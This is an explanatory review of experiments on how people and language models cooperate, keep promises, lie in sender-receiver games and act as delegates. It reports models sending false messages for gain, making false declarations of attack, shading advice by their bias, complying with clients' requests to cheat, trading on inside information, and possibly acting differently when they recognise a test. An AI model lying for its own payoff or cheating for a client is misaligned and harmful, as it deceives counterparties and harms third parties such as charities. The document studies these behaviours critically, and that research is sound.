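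People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with the selfish ones, by nearly a full standard deviation. With about 144 participants in each group, the data are still consistent with people cooperating less with fair agents than with other people, by up to roughly a third of a standard deviation. The lower cooperation with cooperative agents is better established, and more surprising, because participants rated these agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners.

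The difference appears mainly after the two players have talked. All three agents often reached non-binding agreements to cooperate. The cooperative agents always kept their word, the fair agents occasionally broke it, and the selfish agents often did. People broke their own promises most often with selfish agents, then with cooperative agents, then with fair agents, and least often with other people. People also reached agreements more often with fair agents than with each other, which helped offset the promises they then broke.

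### Why promises matter

An earlier experiment shows how much a promise can change in a trust game. In Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), *Trust in times of AI*, the investor could keep 1.25 pounds or trust the trustee. A trustee who honoured this gave up one pound, and the investor then had a 5 in 6 chance of getting 3 pounds and otherwise got nothing. The investor could not tell betrayal from bad luck. On average, trusting was worth

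(5/6) × 3 × (share of trustees who honour trust) = 2.5 × (that share),

so it paid only if more than half of trustees honoured it. Without messages, 46 per cent did, and trusting was worth 1.14 pounds, less than keeping the money. When trustees could write to the investor first, 66 per cent did, and trusting was worth 1.66 pounds.

Some trustees could also choose a promise that ChatGPT had written. Investors believed those promises less, but trustees made promises more often and were even more likely to honour trust. Promises therefore influence the people who make them, even when ChatGPT writes them. Bogliacino and colleagues found evidence that this happens both because people feel guilty about letting down someone who relied on them and because they want to keep their word.

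People should feel less guilt when the partner they disappoint is a machine, as the Americans did in the study by Karpus and colleagues. This may explain why the Chinese students broke more promises to every kind of agent than to people, but not why they treated the fair agents better than the cooperative ones, since both were machines.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people cooperate conditionally. Unlike an agent that always cooperates, they withdraw when others don't reciprocate. People had a new partner each round, so simple fear of retaliation can't explain their behaviour. The explanation has to involve what they learned about that type of agent as a whole. Students who had met several cooperative agents knew that the next one would keep its promise whatever happened, while those who had met several selfish agents knew they couldn't rely much on a promise. Fair agents usually kept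 their promises, but keeping one's own side of the deal still seemed to be the normal thing to do.

The participants' beliefs support this account. Wang and colleagues paid them a bonus for correctly estimating how often others in their group had cooperated. Estimates were highest among those who played with fair agents. Those who played with cooperative agents were split, some expecting others to return the kindness and some expecting them to exploit it. These beliefs predicted participants' cooperation better than any of their opinions of the agent did. However, participants gave their estimates after the last round, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others had done the same.

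The claim that occasional promise-breaking helps is weaker. It rests on a curve relating people's cooperation to how often their agents broke promises. Taken at face value, the published coefficients imply that cooperation peaks when agents break about 18 per cent of their promises, and that above about 39 per cent people cooperate less than they would with agents that never break one. But the curve pools all three characters, and the cooperative agents never broke a promise. The curve may therefore only reflect that people cooperated more with fair agents, which also wrote different messages. To test whether the broken promises themselves matter, researchers would need agents that send the same messages and break a randomly assigned share of their promises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational.

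### When people don't know whether AI is involved

If the word "ChatGPT" puts people off, hiding it might restore cooperation, and Dvorak and colleagues found some support for this. Participants who didn't know whether the other player had delegated the decision behaved as if they were dealing with a person, although they expected delegation to be common. The experiment's design may have contributed. Participants who knew about the AI made separate decisions for a person and for ChatGPT, side by side, while those in the uncertain condition made only one decision. Seeing the two choices together encourages people to treat them differently. Dvorak and colleagues warn that disclosure rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, could reduce cooperation unless public trust in the technology also grows.

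Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, found the opposite effect of uncertainty. Their participants played a public-goods game and a weakest-link game, in which the result depends on whoever makes the least effort. They could not use AI themselves, but knowing that other members of the group might consult it lowered their contributions and effort. They also felt more distant from those members and expected less of them.

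The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed, which suggests that people were still willing to match what others gave but expected them to give less. A conditional cooperator who gives 10 dollars when they expect the group to average 10 will give 8 when they expect an average of 8. If everyone reasons this way, contributions fall even though nobody has become more selfish and no AI has contributed less.

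Both results could be right, because the two studies differ. In the newer one, other players could use AI while the participant could not, which may have seemed unfair. In the older one, every participant also had a turn with ChatGPT's support. The newer games involved groups, where one suspected free rider can discourage everybody.

Wang and colleagues ran all four conditions again, telling participants only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results stayed the same. Over ten rounds with feedback, people apparently responded more to what their partners did than to how they were labelled.

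### The best partner for whom?

When models play one another, the most cooperative model seems to be the best partner. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,535 game-based scenarios, paired 15 models with one another, and Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for 12 of them. But a cooperative model can score much lower with other models than with itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 when paired with itself and 0.65 on average with the other models, mostly because it cannot reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when its partner defects. GPT-5 Nano's score fell only from 0.60 to 0.57.

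The scoring appears to combine answers that each model gave separately, so no model could notice a generous partner and take advantage. In some of these experiments, people did. The first view is right that people can gain from playing with a cooperative model. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned about 50% more with ChatGPT than with each other, but at the expense of the model's client. A company that wants its customers to deal honestly with its agent, or a person who wants an agent to bargain for them, would probably do better with one that cooperates first and stops cooperating if the other side doesn't cooperate.

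Claude Opus 4.6 played roughly this way in Affonso's games without a special prompt. But its partners were programs, and the fair agents that succeeded with people were GPT-4 following instructions, so we don't yet know whether people would respond to Opus the same way.

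## Honesty in sender-receiver games and other games with messages

A model that shares its money might still lie to get more of it. Mei and colleagues' comparison of models with 88,595 people can't show whether models do this, because none of its six games lets players send messages. The studies of models described below include messages, but they didn't use the standard games played with people and had no human players. The evidence that models are more honest than people is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they are more generous.

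### Four kinds of lie

The standard deception game comes from Gneezy's *Deception* (2005). The receiver chooses between two options without knowing what either pays. The sender knows the payoffs and tells the receiver which option will earn the receiver more. The message may be false, and the receiver may ignore it. In the earlier example, Option A pays the sender 10 dollars and the receiver 20, and Option B pays the reverse, so a sender who persuades the receiver to choose B gains 10 dollars at the receiver's expense.

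Senders in such experiments lie more often when they stand to gain more, according to *Incentives and cheating*. Many people seem to fall between strict honesty and pure selfishness, weighing the gain against a reluctance to lie or to harm the receiver. A purely selfish sender would lie for any gain if they expected the receiver to follow the advice.

Changing the payoffs produces four kinds of lie, depending on who gains and who loses. In the table, payoffs are in cents, with the sender's first, and the lying rates come from the meta-analysis by Capraro:

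| Kind of lie | Truth pays | Lie pays | Men who lie | Women who lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 64% | 56% |
| Spiteful | 10, 10 | 9, 5 | no data | no data |
| Altruistic | 10, 10 | 9, 30 | 24% | 17% |
| Helpful to both | 10, 10 | 15, 15 | 74% | 71% |

The first two sets of payoffs are illustrations. The other two come from *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues, 2015), an online experiment with 1,212 people in the United States. In it, 23 per cent told the altruistic lie and 83 per cent told the lie that helped both players.

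The altruistic lie cost the sender one cent and gave the receiver 20 cents more, yet more than three quarters of senders told the truth. They may have disliked lying, but may also have disliked ending up with 9 cents when the receiver got 30. In all the altruistic conditions that Capraro pooled, telling the truth also kept the payoffs closer together, so the results cannot separate the two motives.

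The lie that helps both players is a cleaner test of honesty. Both get 15 cents instead of 10 if the sender lies, so self-interest, generosity and fairness give no reason to tell the truth. The 17 per cent of senders who told the truth anyway gave up a third of what each player could have earned. Results for selfish lies are the hardest to interpret, because a sender who tells the truth may be honest or may want the receiver to have the money.

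### Telling the truth in order to deceive

A sender who expects not to be believed can deceive by telling the truth, which the economist Matthias Sutter called sophisticated deception. How much this distorts the measure of honesty depends on the number of possible messages.

For the die-roll version, Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, assume that a receiver who disbelieves the message picks one of the other five numbers at random. If the receiver believes the message with probability *p*, the chance of a wrong guess is

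- 1 − *p* after a true message;
- *p* + (1 − *p*) × 4/5 after a false one.

The 4/5 is there because a receiver who rejects a false number may still pick the right one by luck. A sender who wants the receiver to guess wrong does better by lying whenever *p* is above 1/6. Telling the truth would be the better way to mislead only if the sender thought that more than five receivers in six would disbelieve the message.

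In Gneezy's game there are only two options, so a receiver who rejects the advice always takes the other one. If the receiver follows the advice with probability *p*, a false message misleads with probability *p* and a true one with probability 1 − *p*. A true message is therefore more likely to mislead than a false one when *p* is below one half, which makes true messages much more ambiguous than in the six-number game. The same ambiguity arises with language models, which can also write something true and expect the other player to reject it.

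Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues avoided the problem by using the variant in which the receiver makes no decision. The computer assigned each sender to group 1 or group 2, and the sender reported one of the two numbers. The sender therefore chose between two divisions of money, as in a dictator game, but one of them required a false statement.

### Lying about one's own move

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, gave 18 models the chance to lie about a move they had just made. In the main game, matching pennies, the model chose A or B and wrote a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. The model earned 20 points if the choices matched, and the other player earned 20 if they differed. A model that had picked A could gain by writing that it had picked B, because the other player, if they believed the message, would pick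 A to avoid a match.

None of the standard prompts mentioned deception, but all of them included the instruction to earn as many points as possible for itself. This gave the model a reason to lie, so "unsolicited" means only that nobody asked it to. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as false if it named a move other than the one the model had made, and they make no claim about the model's intent.

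Each model played the main game 144 times, and played each of four variations equally often:

- a stag hunt, with A as the cooperative option and B as the safe one;
- a game in which every payoff is zero;
- matching pennies in which the other player has already moved, so the message cannot influence anything;
- matching pennies with the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" in the prompt.

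All 18 models sent false messages in at least some of these conditions. The percentages below are reconstructed from the test statistics in the paper, which for these six models match only one set of whole-number counts:

| Model | Main game | All payoffs zero | Other player has already moved | Moral reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
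| Claude 3 Opus | 22 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 19 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These models lied mostly when a lie could increase their payoff. Of the 18 models, 11 sent significantly more false messages in the main game than when the payoffs were zero, and 11 sent more than when the other player had already moved. The moral reminder significantly reduced lying in eight models. It eliminated lying in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B continued to lie fairly often.

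The stag hunt fits this pattern less well, since only four models lied significantly more in the main game than in the stag hunt. Most lies in the stag hunt were announcements of the cooperative option A by a model that had chosen B (244 trials, against 66 for the reverse). Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves, but choosing B was enough for that, since it earned the same points whatever the other player did. Announcing A gained the model nothing and could leave a player who believed the message with no points.

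In matching pennies, if the other player understands the game, a self-interested sender does best by making its messages worthless as evidence, for instance by lying half the time. The highest rate of lying that Taylor and Bergen observed was about 50 per cent, and the models in the table lied much less often. Their lower rates don't prove that they were honest. A message that named no move did not count as a lie, so a model could avoid lying by being evasive. Some of the true messages could also have been sophisticated deception, because the game has only two options and the players' interests are directly opposed.

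Llama 3 70B lied significantly less in the main game when Taylor and Bergen spelled out what the other player knew, which suggests that the model's assumptions about the other player affect how often it lies. They ran this test on only one model, after seeing the main results.

### Better reasoning and more selective lying

Taylor and Bergen also tested whether models that reason better lie more selectively. For each model, they subtracted the rate of false messages in a variation from the rate in the main game, and correlated the difference with the model's scores on two reasoning tests. One test is about cause and effect, and the other is about working out who in a group is telling the truth. All six correlations were positive, and four were significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. They cover only 17 models, because one was no longer available for the reasoning tests.

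In two pairs of related models, the version trained to reason lied considerably more in the main game. Magistral Small, the reasoning model in one pair, lied about half the time, compared with 19 per cent for Mistral Small. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B lied in nearly half of its main games, but its test statistics imply that it also lied in about a quarter of the games with zero payoffs. It therefore lied more often than most models but was not especially selective about when it lied.

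These results are consistent with the finding that reasoning made models less cooperative in most one-shot games. But every prompt gave the model a selfish goal, and a model that follows instructions better would pursue that goal better. As Taylor and Bergen acknowledge, the reasoning versions also differ from the others in how much training they received. The experiment therefore can't show that reasoning itself causes lying. It also had no human group, so it can't show whether any of these rates is higher or lower than people's.

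### Advice from a biased sender

In many conversations, the speaker's interests only partly align with the listener's. A salesperson on commission, for example, wants the customer to be satisfied but also to spend a little too much. Crawford and Sobel analysed such cases in 1982, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turned their theory into a test for language models.

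The sender sees a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and sends a message. The receiver, who cannot see the state, then chooses an action, also between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a bias *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and what they wanted:

- receiver's loss = (action − state)²
- sender's loss = (action − state − *b*)²

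Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the state is 0.50, so the sender wants an action of 0.62. If the receiver believed whatever number the sender reported, the sender would report 0.62. A receiver who foresaw this would subtract 0.12, which would give the sender a reason to exaggerate more, and so on. Precise messages are therefore not credible in equilibrium, but vague ones can be.

With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for states below 0.26 and "high" for states above it. The receiver responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". A sender who sees 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is halfway between the receiver's two responses, and so is indifferent between the messages. A sender who sees 0.20 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, and so has no reason to lie and say "high".

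An equilibrium with three messages is impossible here. For the sender to be indifferent at each boundary, every range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.48 in this case. Even if the first range had zero length, three ranges would need 0 + 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44, and the whole interval has length 1. A smaller bias allows more messages, so theory predicts that communication becomes more precise as the players' interests converge.

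Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The prompts were neutral, told the model to maximise its payoff, or stressed honesty. The table shows how much the messages revealed about the state, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), averaged over the three kinds of prompt. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often.

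| Bias | Messages in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as theory predicts, but always far more than the equilibrium allows. Laboratory studies that the paper cites, such as Cai and Wang (2006), found both patterns in people too. No people played in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether models reveal more than people do.

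### Informative but not truthful

The advisers usually reported the true state plus their bias, although the paper's title calls them truthful. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The messages score so high on information because a receiver who knows this habit can subtract the bias and recover the state. If the receiver instead believes the number is the true state, they will choose the action the sender wanted.

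Adding the bias to the report is a fairly shrewd way to play. A sender who reports the exact state loses *b*² whether or not the receiver knows the report is exact. A sender who adds the bias loses the same amount if the receiver corrects for it, and nothing otherwise. In the level-*k* terms of the 11–20 game, the models played like senders who think one step ahead and expect the receiver to take them literally.

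It is less clear that they lied. Most messages were just numbers, and "0.62" could be a false report of the state or an open recommendation of an action. Stressing honesty in the prompt made almost no difference, as we would expect if the models saw their messages as recommendations. Requiring a full sentence, such as "The state is 0.62", would settle this.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many messages the equilibrium contains. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct range in 84 to 99 per cent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so less often, and the four models without reasoning training almost never did. The researchers conclude that the reasoning models have a strategic ability they don't use unless asked, though they concede that the models may have remembered the formula from training.

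The models were also better off not using this ability. With a bias of 0.12, a sender whose messages reveal everything loses 0.0144 on average when the receiver has learned to read them, compared with 0.0496 for a sender who uses the two equilibrium messages. The models therefore lost nothing by being open, so their openness is weak evidence of what they would do if honesty lowered their payoffs.

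### False declarations of attack

A game with many rounds and many players gives more occasions for deceit. In Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 20 copies of GPT-5 Mini ran small economies for up to 40 rounds. Each copy built industry and military force, could attack its neighbours and take their industry, and drew on a natural resource that all 20 shared. If the resource ran out, everybody lost. (The researchers told the players that they could restore the resource, which was untrue.)

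In most versions, each player could tell its neighbours whom it planned to attack in the next round, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the players then did. They found that 44 per cent of the declarations were false when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65 per cent when it said that lying was allowed.

Players made three kinds of false declaration. In a bluff, the player announces an attack and doesn't carry it out. In a diversion, it announces one target and attacks another. In a backstab, it promises peace and then attacks. When players had permission to lie, diversions doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of all declarations, and bluffs rose less. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4 and 2 per cent of all declarations, but if players rarely promised peace, they could have broken many of those promises without raising that figure much.

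The 44 per cent probably overestimates lying, because the researchers counted any departure from a declaration as a lie. A player that announces an attack may have good reason to call it off a round later if the target has armed itself. Taylor and Bergen's models had already moved when they wrote their messages, so a change of plan cannot explain their false messages. Researchers could measure how often plans change by having the players record them privately.

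The 21-point increase is better evidence of deliberate deception, because permission to lie gives a player no new information about its neighbours. But the permission may also have made players more likely to drop a plan they would otherwise have followed. The experiment also covers only one small model, which was among the least cooperative in Affonso's study.

The overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same when players could see how often their neighbours had told the truth. Declarations seem to have helped the group even though so many were false. With declarations, the shared resource ran out in only 7 per cent of games, compared with 40 per cent without them, although fewer individual players survived.

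### When kindness requires a lie

A high rate of lying isn't always a sign of selfishness. In the altruistic example, a sender can choose 10 cents for each player, or 9 cents for themselves and 30 for the other player. A researcher would count the second choice as generous in a dictator game but as dishonest in the deception game, where it requires a false statement.

Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues looked for this conflict in people by having each participant also play a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. The odds of cooperating were about 3.5 times as high for people who told the altruistic lie as for those who told the truth. When the lie helped both players, the odds were instead about twice as high for those who told the truth. Giving in the dictator game followed the same pattern, but those differences were only borderline significant.

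The second result is surprising if kindness means wanting others to have more money, because the senders' honesty cost the receiver 5 cents. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues suggest that many people follow rules about what is right, such as telling the truth, sharing and cooperating, whatever the financial consequences. For such people, honesty and generosity conflict only when a lie would help someone else at their own expense.

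A single lying rate therefore says little about a model's motives, but the pattern across the four kinds of lie could say a good deal. With the payoffs in the first table and a receiver who makes no decision, three simple types of player would behave as follows:

| Type of player | Selfish lie | Spiteful lie | Altruistic lie | Lie that helps both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants the most for itself | Lies | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Lies |
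| Wants the largest total for the pair | Indifferent | Tells the truth | Lies | Lies |
| Never lies | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |

The second type is the player that Mei and colleagues describe with a preference weight of 0.5. Their payoff function counts only money, so this player has no reason to avoid a selfish lie that moves 10 cents from the receiver to the sender. Even if the function described GPT-4's generosity perfectly, it would not predict that GPT-4 is honest.

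Researchers could measure honesty separately by offering a model the same two divisions of money twice, once as a plain choice and once with a false statement attached to one of them. If the model picks 9 for itself and 30 for the receiver in the plain version, but 10 each when the first option requires a lie, the difference is due to honesty and not to a dislike of getting less than the receiver. The version with a passive receiver suits this test because it needs no second player and leaves no room for sophisticated deception.

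The studies overlap too little to show whether generous models are also honest. GPT-5 Mini cooperated in only 6 per cent of decisions in Affonso's study and made many false declarations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69 per cent, yet as a biased sender it reported the state plus its bias, like the other models. With human partners, GPT-4 kept every promise when told to seek the best joint result and broke many when told to be selfish. In all of these games, the model would be lying for its own side, which is different from cheating at a user's request.

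## Whether game behaviour predicts how a model acts as an agent

A language model acts as an agent when it uses tools to carry out a multi-step task for someone, with effects outside the conversation, such as negotiating with a supplier or filing a tax return. Games would be an easy way to screen such agents if the models that share and cooperate in games also behaved well in these tasks.

Economists have long had the same problem with people. They ask whether people are as generous elsewhere as they are in the laboratory, and whether those who give most in the laboratory also give most elsewhere. A game could rank people correctly and still exaggerate how generous they all are. A company choosing between two models needs only the ranking to carry over, but anyone who claims that models will be kinder agents than people needs the level of generosity to carry over.

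### How well games predict what people do elsewhere

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argued that the scrutiny in a laboratory exaggerates generosity. Their model adds a moral term to the usual financial one:

utility = M(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + W(*a*, *v*)

W is the money value of action *a* to the person, which depends on the stakes *v*. M is the action's moral cost or benefit, which depends on the stakes too, as well as on the strength of the social norm against the action (*n*) and how closely others are watching (*s*). Suppose a dictator can keep 10 dollars or split them equally. Suppose also that keeping everything feels as bad as losing 6 dollars when a researcher is recording the choice, but only as bad as losing 2 dollars in private. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 dollars in the experiment,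 less than the 5 dollars from an equal split, but 8 dollars in private. The same person would therefore share in the experiment and keep the money in private.

Levitt and List also expect behaviour to change with the context, the stakes and who chooses to take part. Their model doesn't always imply that people are less generous outside the laboratory, because everyday life has strong norms and close scrutiny too. Diners tip in towns they never expect to visit again, and open collection baskets in churches let neighbours see what each person gives.

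Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested the ranking. They brought 363 people, mostly current and former students, to a laboratory in London on three days of the same week. On the second day, they played one-shot dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games. On the third, each participant received 30 pounds in notes and coins, and on the way out met a research assistant with one of five requests. These were to help carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Of those asked, 88 per cent carried the boxes, 70 per cent lent their phone, and between a third and three fifths gave money.

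Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight game decisions with six measures of behaviour outside the games, which were the five situations plus the three collections combined. Only one of the 48 correlations was significant at the 5 per cent level. People who sent more as investors tended to give more to the children's charity, with a correlation of 0.54. They consider this result probably spurious, since chance alone would produce about two significant correlations in 48.

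The study could easily have missed weak relationships, because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and in samples of that size a correlation has to reach roughly 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant. The combined measure from all three collections is more informative because it covers 180 people, so a correlation of about 0.15 would be significant (the threshold is higher for roles that half the participants played). No game decision was significantly correlated with the combined measure either.

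Participants were much more consistent from one game to another than between games and behaviour outside them. Two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and some exceeded 0.4. A language model that plays consistently across several games, as in the profiles Affonso reports, may therefore not behave the same way outside them.

The published version of the study, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. It found an average correlation of 0.14 between play in the laboratory and behaviour in the field, and 39.7 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant. At that level, play accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in how people behave in the field. The true correlation may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one.

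### When the game resembles the situation

Games can predict behaviour much better if they resemble it. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) ran four versions of the dictator game, each with one more feature of a real charity collection. A few days later, the participants left another session with 15 euros in cash and passed a woman collecting for a different charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far they followed its links.

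| Version of the dictator game | Average gift, of about €5 | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another participant receives the money | 1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives it | 2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| A charity receives it, and the giver has earned it | 1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| As above, and a collector asks in person | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

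(The values 0.18 and 0.58 are calculated from the increases the paper reports.) Most of the improvement came when people had to earn the money first. People apparently give more freely when an experimenter has just handed them the money. In the second version, those who later gave the collector nothing had given a charity an average of 1.96 euros, which fits Levitt and List's warning about levels.

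The correlation of 0.65 may show little more than that people give similar answers when asked the same thing twice. In the last version, a woman with a bucket asked for money for a charity, and a few days later another woman with a bucket did the same. The result still suggests that a test should be as much like the job as possible.

Donations and interest in volunteering were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people, so no game could have predicted both well. A model's behaviour as an agent probably isn't a single trait either, so a model that is careful with a client's money might still mislead a customer.

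Wang and Navarro-Martinez still see a role for ordinary games, citing other work of theirs in which such games predicted individual behaviours poorly but correlated fairly well with measures that combine many behaviours. This is the best precedent from research on people for using a large set of games to measure a model's general tendencies.

### Why models might be more consistent than people, or less

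People use the same brain in games and in tasks, yet the correlations between their behaviour in the two are low. A model likewise uses the same weights, the numbers fixed during training, to answer in a game and to act in a task. This is a common reason to expect its game behaviour to carry over, but the low correlations in people suggest that it isn't enough.

Repetition is a better reason. A person usually makes each decision once, and a single decision is partly noise. Random noise hides a real relationship according to the formula

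observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game measure × reliability of field measure),

where reliability is the share of the variation that is not noise. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.28 shows up as 0.14. Researchers can run a model hundreds of times in each setting and remove nearly all of this noise, so models could show a stronger relationship than people do. More runs don't help with errors that are the same in every run, however, such as the effect of a particular wording.

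However, a game prompt presents one choice and lists its consequences, while an agent working through a company's invoices first has to notice that there is a choice to make, for instance when a supplier has undercharged by mistake. This difference may matter more for models than for people. A model could answer every question about fairness well and still fail to notice the mistake.

Long tasks also leave more room for lapses. If a model acts properly in 99 per cent of decisions, and the decisions are independent, it has about an 87 per cent chance of lapsing at least once in a task with 200 decisions (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A cooperation rate measured over ten rounds can't distinguish such a model from one that never lapses.

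Agents also work under instructions from a client, often with a goal such as saving money. Phelps and Russell's one-sentence roles greatly changed how much GPT-3.5 gave away. How a model plays without instructions may matter little if no client uses it that way. Training may also make games less predictive, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and this could produce habits that a single-question game never brings out.

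A model may also recognise that it is being tested, because clients rarely ask for a choice between "Option J" and "Option F" with a list of points. Levitt and List's argument about scrutiny suggests that it would then behave better than usual, but it could equally treat the game as an exercise in which defection hurts nobody, and behave worse. Either way, its play would be a poor guide to what it does when the task looks real. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez dealt with this problem by making their requests look unconnected with the experiment, and researchers who test agents need tasks that are just as convincing.

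It is unclear whether a model's behaviour in one game predicts its behaviour even in another game. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Affonso reports that models with high cooperation rates did not demand less, and concludes that cooperation and tough bargaining are separate dimensions. But his figures suggest that cooperative models may be softer bargainers, which would matter to a client using one to negotiate. When models played each other, demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the sum. Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative, demanded 32 to 41 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models, which include the least cooperative, demanded more.

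### Cheating for a client

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how a model acts as an agent, because the model acts for somebody else. In one experiment, 390 people could earn 1 to 6 cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. They wrote instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. Honest reports would earn a person 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time would earn 60 cents.

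The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, without revealing whether the client had written them for a person or a machine. The human agents received a bonus of up to 50 cents for reporting what the client wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The researchers also ran a tax experiment, in which clients earned an income and then had an agent declare it. A 35 per cent tax on declared income went to the Red Cross.

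Both kinds of agent almost always followed honest instructions. They differed when the client wanted as much cheating as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, they complied as follows:

| Request | Human agents | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report a six for every roll | 42% | 93% |
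| Declare no income | 26% | 61% |

In a later run of the die-roll task, compliance was 79 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 98 per cent for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are harder to compare with the human figure of 42 per cent, because the later run used only instructions written for machines and took the median of four answers to each.

Some of these models cooperated readily in games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, nearly always did so in the prisoner's dilemma when Xie, Liu and colleagues tested them. Cooperating with another player evidently did not lead them to refuse when a client asked them to cheat. In the tax experiment, the cheating also hurt a charity, which lost 35 cents for every undeclared dollar.

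Training models to be agreeable could explain both results. An agreeable model may give way to the other player in a game and to the client in a task. If so, the most cooperative models would also be the most willing to cheat on request. Four models are far too few to test this, but the possibility remains, so a validation study should not assume that models which cooperate more in games behave better as agents.

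Warnings reduced cheating, but often not by enough. Köbis and colleagues tried a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that false reports are dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They tested each one in two places, the system prompt and the end of the client's message. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating with any of the six combinations. In the die-roll task, the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the client's message, where a dishonest client is unlikely to put it.

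Clients can get dishonest results without openly asking for them. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they set a dial for a simple program, from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. That program was not a language model, but many businesses give agents instructions that are just as vague. Köbis and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which language-model agents traded on inside information for profit without being told to.

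For people, the evidence that these experiments predict real conduct is stronger than it is for the sharing games. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. For models, the experiments differ greatly from real agentic work. The model writes down ten numbers or declares one income, has no tools and cannot discover anything along the way. The four models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The lesson about design probably still applies, namely that a test of agents needs a client whose wishes conflict with someone else's interests.

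### Whose money it is

Giving away half the money in a dictator game can be generous because the player gives up their own money. The same choice can be disloyal when an agent makes it on the job, since the agent is giving away its client's money, usually without asking.

Araujo and Uhlig give some evidence that models respond to this difference. When the responder in the ultimatum game was a person, all six of their models proposed a lower offer when advising a human proposer than when playing for themselves. Their regression implies a gap of about 3 percentage points for the DeepSeek model and 55 for Llama 3.3, which offered about 80 per cent of 10 dollars when playing for itself but advised a client to offer about 25 per cent. Llama 3.3's own play is therefore a poor guide to its advice. Mistral and the small Llama model still advised clients to offer more than two thirds, and Araujo and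 Uhlig warn that such models would make poor delegates for a profit-maximising firm.

Suppose a company would pay up to 10,000 dollars for a machine that a supplier would sell for as little as 7,000, which leaves a gain of 3,000 dollars to share. An agent that splits the gain equally pays 8,500. One that gives the supplier two thirds pays 9,000, which is more generous by the standards of the dictator game but costs the company an extra 500 dollars per machine. The company could reasonably prefer an agent that pays 7,500, provided it doesn't lie to get that price.

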